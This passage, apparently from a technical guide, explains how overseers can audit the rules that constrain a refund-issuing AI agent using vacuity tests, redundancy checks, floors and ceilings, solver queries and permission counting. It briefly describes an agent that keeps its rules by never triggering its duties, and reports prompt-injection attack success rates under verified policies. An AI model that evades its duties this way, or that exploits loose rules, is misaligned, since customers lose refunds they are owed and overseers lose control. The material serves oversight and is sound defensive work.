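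The dead-trigger test is worth running twice, first with the facts alone and then with the other rules added. The second pass finds the deadlock in the original R6. No run that follows all the rules, including that version of R6, contains a refund, so the solver reports that the triggers of R1, R2 and R5 can never occur.

### R3 reads a flag that does not exist

To run the test on R3, the auditor needs to know when *disputed* can be true. Suppose `get_order` returns the order number, items, total, delivery address and a payment record, but no field called "disputed". The shop's staff use the word, and whoever wrote the rule assumed the software stored it. If the checker treats a missing value as false, the facts include G ¬disputed, and the solver finds no run on which R3 applies. R3 passes the other four tests because nothing is wrong with the formula itself.

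The test is reliable only if the list of facts comes from what the tools actually return. If an auditor took *disputed* from the approved vocabulary and let it be either true or false, the test would produce a run with a disputed order, and R3 would wrongly pass.

Yu and colleagues found a closely related defect, mismatched arguments, which appeared in three airline rules when the compiler ran without its argument check.

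The shop does record disputes, but elsewhere. When a customer contests a charge with the bank, the `dispute_status` field in the payment record changes from "none" to "open", and later to "closed". The overseer ties R3 to that field and also turns it into a precondition:

- **R3, revised.** Pay a refund only if the payment record shows the dispute status "none" or "closed".

The checker should read the field when the agent proposes the refund, not when it first looks up the order, because a repair may come much later and the customer may have contested the charge in the meantime.

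### R1 follows from R6

The revised R6 requires verification before any state-changing call, and R1 requires it before a refund. A run that satisfies R6 but violates R1 would have to include a refund to an unverified customer, which R6 forbids. The solver therefore can't find one, and the test reports R1 as redundant. R6 doesn't follow from R1, because an agent that asks a supervisor to approve a refund for an unverified customer violates only R6.

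In a long rule set, the auditor also needs to know which other rules make a given rule vacuous. *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications* (Maoz and Shalom, 2020) introduced the vacuity core to locate this cause. GR(1) is a restricted form of temporal logic, divided into assumptions and guarantees, for which software can build a controller efficiently. For the refund agent, the auditor can delete the other rules one at a time, restoring a rule only if R1 no longer follows from those left. This leaves R6 as the cause.

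Redundant rules are common in practice. Fisman and colleagues report an earlier experiment on the specification of a real hardware block, where 9 of 17 formulas were redundant. Maoz and Shalom found that vacuities were also common in GR(1) specifications from the literature, and that removing vacuous elements can make synthesis much faster. Both results concern specifications for hardware and controllers, so they don't give a rate for agent policies. But specialists in writing formulas produced those specifications, and policies that a language model drafts from company prose are unlikely to be less redundant.

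An auditor who deletes redundant rules should rerun the test after each deletion. Two copies of the same rule imply each other, so the test marks both as redundant, and deleting both removes the protection.

It is safer to keep R1. A later revision might exempt small goodwill refunds from R6, and without R1 those refunds would no longer require an identity check, perhaps without anyone noticing. Fisman and colleagues make a similar point about specifications that designers still plan to refine. They prefer the simpler version when software will build a system from the rules, because the system is smaller and takes less time to build. The refund agent's checker only has to evaluate one more short condition, so removing R1 would simplify little. The overseer keeps R1 and notes beside it that R6 currently implies it.

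### Rules about amounts

All these tests can miss redundancy if the solver treats numerical conditions as unrelated symbols. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging* gives the example of a requirement that, within 10 seconds, either a vehicle's speed exceeds 100, or it exceeds 80 within a further 10 seconds. Any speed above 100 is also above 80, so the first condition is redundant. A solver cannot detect this if the two speed conditions are encoded only as p and q. For simple thresholds, the auditor can add the missing fact ("above 1,000 implies above 500") or divide the amounts into non-overlapping bands.

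Some rules can be recognized as redundant only by considering several steps together. Suppose the shop allows at most three refunds in a conversation, each of at most 500, and someone adds a limit of 1,500 on the total. The new limit can never bind, but showing this requires adding up refunds across steps. *Translation of Temporal Logic for Efficient Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis (Full Version)* (Heim and Dimitrova, 2024) gives a similar case in which a number either grows by one at each step or jumps to 10,000. A further rule requires it to reach at least 10,000 again and again, which it will do anyway. Standard translations replace each numerical condition with a symbol and lose the relationship between the conditions. Heim and Dimitrova's software recovers it by deriving facts that must hold throughout a run. No program can settle every question of this kind, because checking whether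 such rules are realizable is undecidable in general. An auditor should therefore treat "no answer" as a third possible result and review those rules by hand.

### Replacing one part of a rule

The idle-part test puts inherent vacuity into a form that a solver can check. Fisman and colleagues call a rule φ inherently vacuous if it has a part ψ for which

φ ≡ ∀x.φ[ψ ← x].

As in the model-checking test, x may follow any pattern of true and false, but the altered rule must now be equivalent to the original, not just hold in one system. Their example has two rules about a device that grants requests:

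G(busy → F grant) ∧ G(¬busy → F grant)

Replacing *busy* with x gives G(x → F grant) ∧ G(¬x → F grant). At each step, x is either true or false, so one of the two halves applies, and both require an eventual grant. The new formula is therefore equivalent to G F grant, "at every step, there is eventually a grant". The original is too, because the device is always either busy or not busy, so *busy* has no effect on what the formula requires.

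The simpler version can reveal a consequence that is hard to see in the original. On a finite run, G F grant depends only on the last step, so two rules that each look like a promise of good service would together require an agent to end every conversation with a grant.

The replaced version always implies the original, because x can follow the same pattern as ψ. The solver therefore only has to check whether the original implies the replaced version, by searching for a run that satisfies φ ∧ ¬φ[ψ ← x]. If there is none, the two versions are equivalent.

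This definition covers every rule that is vacuous in every system. Fisman and colleagues prove that any such rule has a single part that never matters, so the reason for the vacuity cannot be different in each system. Suppose instead that for every part of the rule, there is some system that satisfies the rule and in which that part matters. We can treat all these systems as one system with several possible starting points. The combined system still satisfies the rule, and every part matters somewhere in it, so it does not satisfy the rule vacuously. This contradicts the assumption that the rule is vacuous in every system.

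The test can expose an error without showing how to correct it. Suppose a policy has the form "if p, then A and B; if not p, then A and C", and the author accidentally omits the "not". Both rules now apply when p is true, so the test reports the second A as redundant. Deleting that A would remove the redundancy, but the policy would still require nothing when p is false.

For a closed system, where every statement is treated alike, the test takes polynomial space. Its memory use grows no faster than a fixed power of the rule's length, although its running time can still grow exponentially. Checking satisfiability has the same worst case. For an open system, where the environment controls some statements, the test takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, on the order of 2 to the power 2ⁿ for a rule of length n. Checking realizability has the same worst case. An auditor with enough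 computing power for the corresponding satisfiability or realizability check can usually run this test too.

The open test finds vacuous clauses that the closed test misses. Take the rule "after a refund, notify the customer at the next step, or the customer confirms receipt at the step after that". Some runs satisfy it through the customer's confirmation alone, so the closed test detects no problem. But an agent that must satisfy the rule whatever the customer does has to send the notice, because it can't see whether the customer will confirm until it's too late to notify. The confirmation clause therefore doesn't change what the agent must do.

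Assumptions need the same scrutiny. If they contradict one another, no run can meet them all, so the guarantees never constrain the agent. A guarantee that follows from the assumptions alone doesn't constrain the agent either, because it holds whenever the assumptions do, whatever the agent does. Fisman and colleagues mention an earlier hardware project that checked for both problems.

### Testing a rule against a plan or a model

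Once there is a plan, or a model of the agent and its environment, the auditor can check whether a rule constrains anything in it. Hardware engineers met this problem first, when a model checker would confirm that every request gets an acknowledgement and they would later discover that the model never produced a request. Beer and colleagues at IBM published the first systematic method for detecting this in 1997. After a rule passes, their method replaces one selected part of it with "false" and runs the model checker again. For G(request → F acknowledged), the altered rule is equivalent to G ¬request. If it also passes, the model never produces a request, so the original rule passed vacuously.

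If the altered rule fails, the model checker returns a counterexample, which is a run where a request occurs and the system responds correctly. Engineers call this run an interesting witness because it shows the rule taking effect.

Kupferman and Vardi extended the method to every part of a rule. A part that makes the rule easier to keep becomes "false", and a part that makes it harder to keep, such as a trigger, becomes "true". In each case the replacement is the most demanding one possible, so if the rule still holds, it would hold with anything in that place. R5 has the form G(refund → (original_card ∨ gateway_down)), and its three basic statements give three altered rules:

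| Replacement | Altered rule | Holds in the original plan? |
|---|---|---|
| *refund* becomes true | At every step, there is a payment to the original card or an outage | No |
| *original_card* becomes false | Refunds only during an outage | No |
| *gateway_down* becomes false | Refunds only to the original card | Yes |

The original plan pays 120 to the customer's card, so it doesn't use the exception for outages. A witness for the exception would be a run in which the status service reports an outage and the agent pays by bank transfer. An overseer can read such a run far more easily than a formula and may notice that the rule wasn't meant to permit it.

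Researchers have disagreed about how to define vacuity when a statement occurs more than once in a rule. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, discuss the rule "if p is true now, it is true at the next step". Under the oldest definition, this rule is vacuous in p if replacing p with any formula built from statements already in the model doesn't change whether the model satisfies the rule. Adding an unrelated statement to the model allows new replacements, which can change the verdict. An auditor would not want the verdict on a refund rule to change because someone added a logging flag. The definition of Fisman and colleagues avoids this for rules of the kind used here, because its fresh statement x doesn't depend on what else the model contains.

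### Which warnings deserve attention

IBM researchers found that typically about 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. They add, in the passage that Gurfinkel and Chechik quote, that vacuous passes "always point to a real problem" in the design, the specification or the environment.

A vacuity warning doesn't always indicate a fault. Ben-David and Kupferman, in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results*, cite the rule that a traffic light eventually turns green whenever a car approaches. Many traffic lights turn green at regular intervals whether or not a car is waiting, so the car makes no difference and a vacuity checker flags the rule. Nothing is wrong with the light or the rule, which engineers also apply to lights that do respond to cars. Ben-David and Kupferman report that designers faced with many such warnings tend to ignore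 all of them, and that the makers of some tools have limited the warnings to a few kinds so that users don't lose patience.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. IBM's method did not test every part of a formula, because its developers thought some replacements gave uninteresting results. The traffic-light warning comes from replacing the trigger. Replacing the demand instead gives "no car ever approaches", and if that holds in a model of a road junction, the model is broken. "Always" may well have been nearly true for the narrower check on new designs.

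But a restricted check can miss real problems. In *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, Purandare and Somenzi examined a circuit that multiplies numbers. IBM's method found no problem with the circuit's specification. They then replaced each basic statement in one formula in turn, and 20 of the 24 altered formulas still passed. Investigating these, they found that the model never set one of its inputs, that an overflow could corrupt part of the result, and that the formula's trigger was unnecessary. They could check all the replacements in a single run, with little extra time. They also reported an unhelpful warning, which showed only that a rule for the dining philosophers, a standard puzzle about sharing chopsticks, had a shorter equivalent form.

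Ben-David and Kupferman therefore propose keeping the thorough check and ranking its warnings. They calculate the probability that the altered rule holds on a random run, where each basic statement is true or false with probability ½ at each step. The less likely the altered rule is to hold, the more surprising it is that the system satisfies it, and the higher the warning ranks. For G(request → F ready), one altered rule is G ¬request, which has probability 0 on an endless random run because a request almost surely comes. The other is G F ready, which has probability 1. The warning for G ¬request therefore ranks at the top and the one for G F ready at the bottom. The order is the same for a short conversation. Over four steps, G ¬request has probability 1/16, while G F ready has probability ½ because it only requires *ready* at the last step.

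Many rules have the form G(…), and each of these has probability 0 or 1 on an endless random run, so ranking them by probability is crude. Ben-David and Kupferman therefore drop the outer G and measure how far the replacement lowers the probability at a single step. The table applies this to four warnings that the refund agent's original plan produces. It uses the first version of R3 and treats "refund above 500" and "open request from a verified customer" as single statements.

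| Rule | What the altered rule requires | Probability before | Probability after | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2 | No refund above 500 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| R3 | No disputed order | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| R5 | Refunds only to the original card | 7/8 | 3/4 | 1/8 |
| R4 | Payment within two steps instead of three | 15/16 | 7/8 | 1/16 |

For R5, a random step breaks the original rule only if there is a refund, it does not go to the original card, and the gateway is up. The probability of this is ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8. Without the exception for outages, the first two conditions are enough, so the probability doubles to 1/4.

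The ranking sensibly puts R4 last. The plan pays at the first opportunity, so it never uses the rest of the deadline, which needs no investigation. But R2 and R3 tie for first place, even though R2 is harmless here (the refund happens to be 120) while R3 could never have stopped a payment. The ranking can't separate them because it is based on coin flips, which reflect only a formula's form and not how the shop works. It is useful for deciding what to read first when there are hundreds of warnings, but with six rules it is better to find the cause of each warning.

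### Every state a repair can reach

A single plan is the wrong test of whether a delegated agent's rules constrain anything. R2 and the outage clause of R5 do nothing in the original plan, but an overseer who deleted them for that reason would not have them when the plan fails. If the card gateway goes down, R5 determines whether the agent may use a bank transfer. R2 can matter too if the customer is returning one item from an order worth 640 and the transfer service only handles whole orders, because the agent might then propose to refund all 640 and charge the customer again for the items they are keeping.

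The auditor therefore needs a model that contains every tool call the agent could make and every result the environment could return, restricted only by the rules. For the refund agent, this model is very small by model-checking standards. It has six true-or-false statements (*request*, *verified*, *approved*, *disputed*, *gateway_down* and *notified*) and five possibilities for the refund: none, or one of the four combinations of amount (above 500 or not) and method (original card or not). That gives at most 2⁶ × 5 = 320 combinations, plus a counter for R4's deadline.

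| Rule or clause | In the original plan | In all states that repairs can reach |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | At work | At work, though R6 implies it |
| R2 | Trigger never occurs | Applies if a repair refunds more than 500 |
| R3, first version | Trigger never occurs | Trigger never occurs |
| R3, revised | Dispute condition makes no difference | Blocks payment if the customer has contested the charge |
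| R4, third step of the deadline | Unused | Used if a card payment fails and the agent checks the gateway before paying by transfer |
| R5, outage clause | Unused | Applies if the gateway is down |
| R6 | At work | At work |

Only the first version of R3 is idle in both columns. The wider model separates it from R2, which the ranking could not do.

A useful rule will look vacuous if the auditor's model leaves out a tool result that can occur. Including events that cannot occur is more dangerous, because a vacuous rule will then appear to constrain the agent and the audit will produce no warning to investigate. R3 would be missed this way in a model where orders carry an invented flag.

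A rule may also do nothing because the code around the language model already enforces it. *FCP* (2026) describes a method that proves, before an agent runs, which rules hold whatever the model outputs and which depend on the model's behaviour. This helps an overseer because a rule that the code already enforces may seem unnecessary until someone changes the code. The method's proof applies only to the code and prompt it examined.

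Auditors will often have to build their own vacuity tests. Commercial model checkers routinely test for vacuity after a rule passes, according to *Bounded Loops* (2026), but no automatic equivalent exists for the commands and test suites that most agent systems use as checks. The paper calls vacuity testing the most promising technique for agent developers to borrow from formal verification, but doesn't attempt it.

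### Agents that keep a rule by avoiding its trigger

R4 passes all these tests and still has a gap. It protects only *verified* customers, and the agent decides whether to start the identity check. An agent that never calls `verify_identity` therefore never owes anyone a payment and keeps all six rules, just as an idle agent did under the original R6. The revision of R6 made refunds possible without obliging the agent to work towards one. (An agent may also escape its duties by making an assumption about its environment false, which calls for a different test.)

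The dead-trigger test cannot find this, because runs on which the agent verifies a customer are possible, even though a particular agent may never produce one. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) raises the same problem for agents trained by reinforcement learning to satisfy a temporal formula. Such an agent can satisfy the formula even if parts of it had no influence on what the agent learned. The paper argues for measuring vacuity on the agent's successful runs, and compares the check to mutation testing, in which programmers plant errors in a program to see whether their tests detect them.

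One remedy is to give the duty a trigger that the agent does not control. "Start the identity check within two steps of a refund request" would work for the refund agent, because only the customer can make a request. To find rules that may need this remedy, the auditor can check who controls each statement in the trigger of every rule that requires an action.

A system can also ignore a trigger by acting all the time. Kress-Gazit and Torfah (2019), in *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems*, describe a controller that shares a resource between two processes. It must never grant both access at once, and it must eventually answer every request. A controller that grants access to each in turn, without looking at the requests, satisfies both rules. For a system that grants only on request, they suggest G(request ↔ F grant), but no controller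 can guarantee this formula as written. If the first request comes at the second step, the grant that answers it also makes *F grant* true at the first step, when there was no request. It is safer to record which requests are still open and allow grants only for those.

Software that builds controllers from rules can avoid such solutions. The formulas used for R1 to R6 describe each run separately, so none of them can require that a customer gets verified on at least one run. The synthesis tool PARTY can add that kind of requirement. It looks for a system that follows the rules on every run but breaks each altered, stricter version of a rule on at least one run. That run is a witness that the replaced part of the rule matters. The tool can then search for another system that keeps all these witnesses and adds more.

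PARTY's developers tested whether this brings a system closer to what its designer intended. They took three complete specifications for controllers with two clients, deleted some of the rules, and ran the tool on the rest. In all three cases, it eventually produced a system that also satisfied the deleted rules. The results are encouraging, but three small examples don't show that the method can generally recover missing rules, and the developers say there is no guarantee that it will. For some specifications the search never ends, because a larger system with more witnesses always exists.

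Language-model agents aren't built this way, but an overseer can borrow the requirement and ask for a witness run for every rule before approving the set. For R4, this would be a run in which a customer asks for a refund, passes the identity check and is paid in time. The idle agent could not produce this run, but an agent that paid every verified customer, whether or not they had asked for a refund, easily could. That agent would not break any of the six rules.

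## Finding actions the rules permit but nobody intended

Testing the rules alone cannot reveal that they permit something unintended, such as paying customers who never asked for a refund. Asking a solver for an action that the rules both allow and forbid does not help, because the result is "unsatisfiable" for any constraint set, however loose. The auditor needs a second statement of what the overseer meant, so that the solver can search for an action that one allows and the other forbids.

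An overseer's separate statement of what the rules are meant to achieve can be much shorter than the rules and leave a lot open. If it were complete, it might as well replace them. For example, "Money goes only to the card that paid or to the customer's balance with the shop" is one sentence, and it applies however many payment rules there are. The statement works best if someone who didn't write the rules writes it, starting from what could go wrong, because a paraphrase of the rules would repeat their mistakes. When the statement and the rules disagree, either may be wrong. *Quantifying Permissiveness of Access Control Policies* (Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues, 2022) points out that people make errors when they write down the properties a policy should have, just as they do when they write the policy.

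### Floors and ceilings

AutoCedar, the system by Vatsa and colleagues that turns written requirements into Cedar access rules, compares each policy with floors and ceilings. A floor is a set of requests that the policy must allow. A ceiling is a bound on one kind of request, its scope, and within that scope the policy must refuse everything outside the bound. (A request here is a proposed action together with its circumstances. For the refund agent that means a tool call, and "call" avoids confusion with the customer's own request.) If P is the permit set, F a floor, and C a ceiling with scope S, the policy must satisfy

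F ⊆ P and P ∩ S ⊆ C

for every floor and every ceiling. The sign ⊆ means "is contained in", and P ∩ S is the part of the permit set that falls within the scope. Both conditions are necessary, since a policy that refuses everything satisfies all ceilings and a policy that allows everything satisfies all floors. Anything inside the ceilings but outside the floors is open, and the policy may allow or refuse it.

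For refunds, the overseer might write:

- **Floor.** Allow a refund of up to 500 to a verified customer who has asked for it, if no dispute is open. Pay it to the original card, or as store credit while the card gateway is down.
- **Ceiling.** Allow a refund only if a verified customer has asked for it, no dispute is open, the amount is no more than the customer paid, and a supervisor has approved it if it exceeds 500. It may go only to the original card or, while the gateway is down, to store credit.

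The auditor uses a solver to find a refund that the rules allow but the ceiling does not. It returns one counterexample at a time, so the auditor deals with each and runs the solver again. The first might be a refund to a verified customer who never asked for one. The next might be a refund of 480 on an order that cost 120, because none of the six rules compares the refund with the price. If the overseer changes `issue_refund` to reject any call without an open request or for more than the customer paid, the auditor notes that the rules still permit both refunds and only the tool blocks them.

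The third counterexample is a bank transfer of 120 to a verified customer while the gateway is down. R5 allows "any method" during an outage, but the overseer was thinking of store credit. A bank transfer goes to whatever account details somebody typed into the chat, so a thief who had passed the identity check with stolen details could collect the money. The same transfer was the agent's first idea for a repair when the card payment failed.

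### Approving the target in small pieces

An overseer can get floors and ceilings wrong as easily as rules. AutoCedar therefore has a reviewer approve small conditions one at a time, each shown next to the sentence it came from, and the software then combines them. The reviewer may be a person or a language model. In the album example, band members and the producer may download tracks, but nobody may download a track under embargo. The software creates one floor for band members and another for the producer, and adds to each the condition that the track is not under embargo.

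The ceiling depends on whether the document lists every way to get permission. If the list is complete, the ceiling is the union of the floors, and the policy must allow exactly those requests. If the list is open, only the restrictions become ceilings. If the document leaves this unclear, AutoCedar prompts the reviewer to decide. For R5, the question would be whether the overseer can name every method the agent may use in an outage. An overseer who had to answer it would probably have named only store credit.

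Before the reviewer sees a condition, a solver checks that it allows some requests in its scope but not all of them. A condition that excludes nothing cannot be a correct translation of a restriction. Vatsa and colleagues note that such checks catch only conditions that cannot be right. R5 as a whole passes because it refuses two of the three payment methods whenever the gateway is up. If an auditor ran the check separately for each state of the environment, it would flag R5 during outages, when its condition allows every payment method. Running it separately by amount would also flag R2 for refunds up to 500, which the overseer wants to go through without approval, so someone would have to read the warnings.

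Once the target is fixed, a language model writes the policy, and each failed check returns a counterexample and an instruction to tighten or loosen the policy. Vatsa and colleagues demonstrated this by deleting the embargo rule from a finished policy. The solver found a case in which the producer, who was not a band member, downloaded a track under embargo, and the software returned an instruction to tighten the policy. The model cannot change the target to make its policy pass.

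The evaluation of AutoCedar used 200 cases with a reference policy. AutoCedar's policy allowed exactly the same requests as the reference in 178 cases, against 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. Three runs did not finish. The other 19 policies satisfied all their floors and ceilings but were wrong because the approved target was wrong. In 17 of these, a floor included requests that the reference refuses. Reviewers should read floors at least as carefully as ceilings, because a floor that is too wide forces the policy to allow requests it should refuse, while a ceiling that is too wide only fails to catch such a mistake.

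A language model wrote the requirements in this test from structured specifications, so they were clearer than most company policies. Vatsa and colleagues have not yet evaluated the system with human reviewers, but they did try it on requirements documents from three existing projects, from which they derived 316 requests with known correct answers. AutoCedar's vocabulary could express 270 of these requests, and its policies decided 268 correctly. The vocabulary from direct generation could express 253, and its policies decided only 109 correctly, mainly because the vocabulary for the largest project was too generic to keep the distinctions the rules depended on.

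Another of their experiments separates the benefit of stating the intention from the benefit of checking policies against it. On 100 tasks with ready-made floors and ceilings, GPT-5.5 wrote a passing policy in one attempt 85 times from the requirements alone and 84 times when it could also read the floors and ceilings. Reading them did reduce the average number of violations per task, from 15.6 to 0.3. With repeated checking by the solver, the model passed 94 tasks, and with the directions added it passed all 100.

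### Errors that no intention could explain

Some rules are so loose that an auditor can find the error without knowing what the overseer meant. Amazon's AgentCore Policy, a service that checks agents' tool calls, uses Cedar Analysis to find such rules. Cedar Analysis is an open-source tool that translates Cedar rules into formulas for a solver. In AWS's example, a rule lets an agent apply a bulk discount if the order is for at least 100 units, if it is for fewer than 100, or if the customer has Platinum status. The tool reports that this rule always allows the action, because the conditions that seem restrictive individually cover every order when combined.

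Some errors appear only when rules are combined. In another of AWS's examples, one rule permits refunds below 100 for Gold customers, and a second prohibits refunds below 500 for Gold and Platinum customers. A prohibition overrides a permission in Cedar, so no Gold customer can get a refund, even though the first rule appears to allow it. AgentCore checks the whole set when a developer attaches it to a gateway, the checkpoint that all tool calls pass through, and rejects the set if it finds such an error. Because this set is too strict, a floor requiring that small Gold refunds be permitted would reveal the problem, but a ceiling on what the rules may permit would not.

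According to AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, the tool also reports permissions that another already covers, permissions whose conditions can never hold, and actions that the policy set always denies. Its developers proved in Lean that the translation into formulas is exact, so the results hold for every request the policy could receive, not just a handful of test cases.

These checks catch only extreme cases, so a rule that is nearly as bad can pass. Suppose the discount rule said "fewer than 99" instead of "fewer than 100". It would refuse only orders for exactly 99 units from customers without Platinum status, but it would pass because it no longer allows every order. R5 would pass too. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* lists "overly permissive" policies among the problems the service identifies. An overseer could easily take this to include rules like R5, but the service has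 no statement of what the overseer meant.

Developers can also turn the check off. Classmethod's developer walkthrough *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* adds a rule with the validation mode set to ignore all findings. An overseer who hears that a policy "passed" should ask which mode the developer used.

### What "no counterexample" covers

An overseer can also list specific things that must never happen and have a solver look for each. Zhang and colleagues do this in ActGov with the query

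∃r, v. Domain(r) ∧ Policy(r, v) ∧ ¬Safe(r, v).

Here r is a record of a proposed tool call and its circumstances, and v is the decision on it, such as "allow" or "deny". The query is satisfiable if, for some possible record, the policy gives a decision that the safety condition rules out. Zhang and colleagues deploy a policy set only when every such query is unsatisfiable.

That result covers only the safety conditions on the list, in situations that a record can describe. A record has a fixed set of fields, such as whether the action sends something out of the system or where an argument came from, and each field has a few possible values. Ordinary code fills in most fields, but a language model fills in some that require reading, including whether the recipient of a payment came from the user or from text that an attacker planted. If the model mislabels the recipient, the proof still holds,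 because the policy makes the correct decision for the record it receives, even though that record is false.

On the AgentDyn benchmark, attackers achieved their goal in 0.4 to 0.7% of test cases under the verified policies, compared with 3.6 to 11.1% with no defence. On AgentDojo, no attack succeeded under these policies. The protection was strong in practice, but because some attacks succeeded, an auditor should not report "unsatisfiable" as a proof that attacks are impossible.

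Whether the solver can find the problem with R5 in the refund agent's rules depends on which fields the model records. The model used to search for vacuous rules recorded only whether a refund went to the original card. That was enough to show that the outage clause has an effect, but store credit and bank transfers have the same value in that model, so no query over it could distinguish the method the overseer wanted from the one nobody intended. The auditor should first try to write the ceiling using the model's existing fields, and add a field wherever they can't express it.

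A list of prohibited outcomes limits what the agent may do, but it does not show whether the agent can still do its job. When Zhang and colleagues took policies built for AgentDojo and used them on AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 10% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 60% under policies built for AgentDyn. A short list of actions the policies must permit, taken from AgentDyn's ordinary tasks, could have revealed this problem before anything ran.

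### R5 is too loose only when the gateway is down

One counterexample proves that the rules allow something unwanted, but it doesn't show how much. Eiers and colleagues measure this by counting the requests a policy allows, using software that counts the solutions of a formula instead of finding just one. Dividing this count by the number of possible requests gives the probability that the policy would allow a request picked at random.

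Suppose an order worth 1,000 has an open refund request and no dispute. The refund can be any whole amount from 1 to 1,000, issued by one of three methods (original card, store credit or bank transfer), with the customer verified or not and with or without a supervisor's approval. That makes 1,000 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 12,000 possible calls.

When the gateway is up, the customer must be verified and the money must go to the original card. The 500 possible amounts from 1 to 500 are allowed with or without approval, which makes 1,000 calls. The 500 larger amounts are allowed only with approval, which brings the total to 1,500. When the gateway is down, R5 allows the same 1,500 calls for each of the three methods.

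| | Gateway up | Gateway down |
|---|---|---|
| Floor: calls the rules must allow | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Calls the rules allow | 1,500 | 4,500 |
| Ceiling: calls the overseer would accept | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| Excess | 0 | 1,500 |

The ceiling for an outage includes payments to the card as well as store credit. Trying to pay the card is pointless during an outage, but it doesn't send money to the wrong place.

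Bank transfers make up the whole excess, and they are a third of what the rules allow during an outage. When the gateway is working, the rules allow exactly what the overseer intended, so an auditor who tested them on a normal day, or read a month of logs without an outage, would find nothing wrong. An average over time would hide most of the problem. If the gateway is down 1% of the time, the rules allow an average of 1,530 calls, compared with the 1,515 the overseer intended. But the agent changes its plan when a card payment fails, so its repairs are concentrated in that 1%. The auditor should count calls separately for each state that can trigger a repair.

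The word "any" in R5 also makes the permit set depend on the tool schema. If the shop added a fourth payment method, the rules would allow 6,000 calls during an outage although nobody had edited them. Naming the method avoids this:

- **R5, revised.** Pay to the original card, or as store credit if the card gateway is down.

This brings the count for an outage down to 3,000, and a new payment method stays blocked until the overseer decides to add it.

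An auditor can count the permitted calls without checking all 12,000. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024) describes how AWS groups the cases that a policy treats alike and tests one from each group. The refund rules treat all amounts up to 500 alike and all larger amounts alike, so there are 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 groups of 500 calls. Under the original R5, the rules allow three groups with the gateway up and nine with it down, which again gives 1,500 and 4,500 permitted calls.

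AWS needs the shortcut to warn customers whose data is open to the public. AWS counts a policy as public if it allows requests from more than 2²⁴ internet addresses (about 16.8 million), not counting access by known and trusted parties. It chose this limit, which is the size of the largest block a single organisation owns, after talking to customers. In a test on 700,000 policies, the check took under three seconds for 99.999% of them. The limit is very coarse, but customers can benefit from it without writing a specification.

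The groups can also help an overseer who finds it hard to state a ceiling in advance. *Stratified abstraction of access control policies* describes the engine behind IAM Access Analyzer, an AWS service that summarises everything a policy allows in a short list of findings for people to judge. For the original R5, such a list would have nine lines for an outage. One would be "verified customer, bank transfer, up to 500, no approval", which an overseer is far more likely to object to than the words "by any method".

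The share of possible requests that a policy allows can be misleading if most possible requests would never occur. Eiers and colleagues discuss a policy from an online help forum that was meant to give a few specific users access to stored files. One entry in the list of users ended in a wildcard, which matches any text, so the policy allowed about 84 billion user identifiers out of some 2.5 × 10³⁶ possible ones with up to 20 characters. That share is practically zero, which suggests a strict policy, but 84 billion is obviously too many identifiers for a handful of people. With the wildcard removed, the count dropped to exactly two. An auditor can avoid the problem by counting only users and resources that exist, if there is a list of them.

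### Comparing rules about whole conversations

Rules in temporal logic allow or forbid whole runs, and the number of possible runs grows with every step. In *A Weakness Measure for GR(1) Formulae*, Cavezza, Alrajeh and György compare such rules by how fast the number of allowed runs grows. They developed the measure to compare assumptions about a system's environment. Usually, one assumption counts as weaker than another if the other implies it, but often neither implies the other.

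Three statements a, b and c have eight combinations of true and false at each step. The rule G(a ∧ b) allows two of them and G c allows four. Neither rule implies the other, but over n steps the first allows 2ⁿ runs and the second allows 4ⁿ. For simple rules of this kind, the measure is the logarithm of the number of allowed combinations, with the total number of combinations as the base. It equals log₈ 2 = 1/3 for the first rule and log₈ 4 = 2/3 for the second. A rule that forbids nothing scores 1.

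The formula for the original R5 allows seven of the eight combinations of its three statements (*refund*, *original_card* and *gateway_down*) and scores log₈ 7 ≈ 0.94. Without the exception for outages, it would allow six and score about 0.86. This small difference compounds, so over ten steps the exception multiplies the number of allowed runs by (7/6)¹⁰ ≈ 4.7.

A rule that something must happen again and again doesn't slow this growth on endless runs, because the event can always come later. Cavezza and colleagues therefore add a second number, which measures the runs that such a rule excludes. In their lift example, "somebody presses button 1 again and again" and "somebody presses button 2 or 3 again and again" both score 0.79 on the first number. On the second they score 0.70 and 0.60, so the assumption about button 1 excludes more and is stricter.

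The measure separated 89% and 79% of the pairs of candidate assumptions for two versions of a hardware communication protocol, while implication separated 64% and 69%. But the measure can miss a difference that implication finds. For example, "stop at every step" is stricter than "once stopped, stay stopped", yet both score 0. The computation took 15 hours for 158 candidates from a larger version of the protocol. Customer conversations end, so an auditor of the refund agent can simply count the allowed runs up to a fixed length.

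### A large count can be harmless and a small one dangerous

In December 2021, AWS updated the permissions of its own automated support systems and accidentally included an action that reads the files customers have stored. Eiers and colleagues later counted what a simplified version of the policy allowed, with resource names of up to 100 characters:

| Version of the policy | Actions | Requests allowed |
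|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 24 | 4.09 × 10¹³⁸ |
| After the update | 47 | 2.22 × 10²⁰⁵ |
| After AWS removed the unwanted action | 46 | 1.78 × 10²⁰⁵ |

They present the case as an argument for counting requests instead of actions. Removing a different action, one that only describes a job, would have left the count at 2.22 × 10²⁰⁵, so the count does single out the file-reading action to some degree. But the rest of the update, which AWS kept, multiplied the count by more than 10⁶⁶, and the dangerous action raised it by only another 25%. The harmless part would therefore have set off an alarm based on the count. The count depends on how many resource names an action applies to, regardless of what the resources contain. In fact, GitHub users recognised the danger after a bot published the change there.

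An auditor should therefore record the worst allowed outcome next to the count. For the original R5 during an outage, that is a bank transfer of 500 to a stranger without approval, or of 1,000 if a supervisor has been deceived.

Counts of single calls also miss harm that takes several steps. If a customer wants 900 back and no supervisor is available, the agent can pay 450 twice, because R2 applies to neither payment and each is within the ceiling. To prevent this, the overseer must set a ceiling for the whole run, such as "the total refunded on an order without approval never exceeds 500", and the checker must keep a running total.

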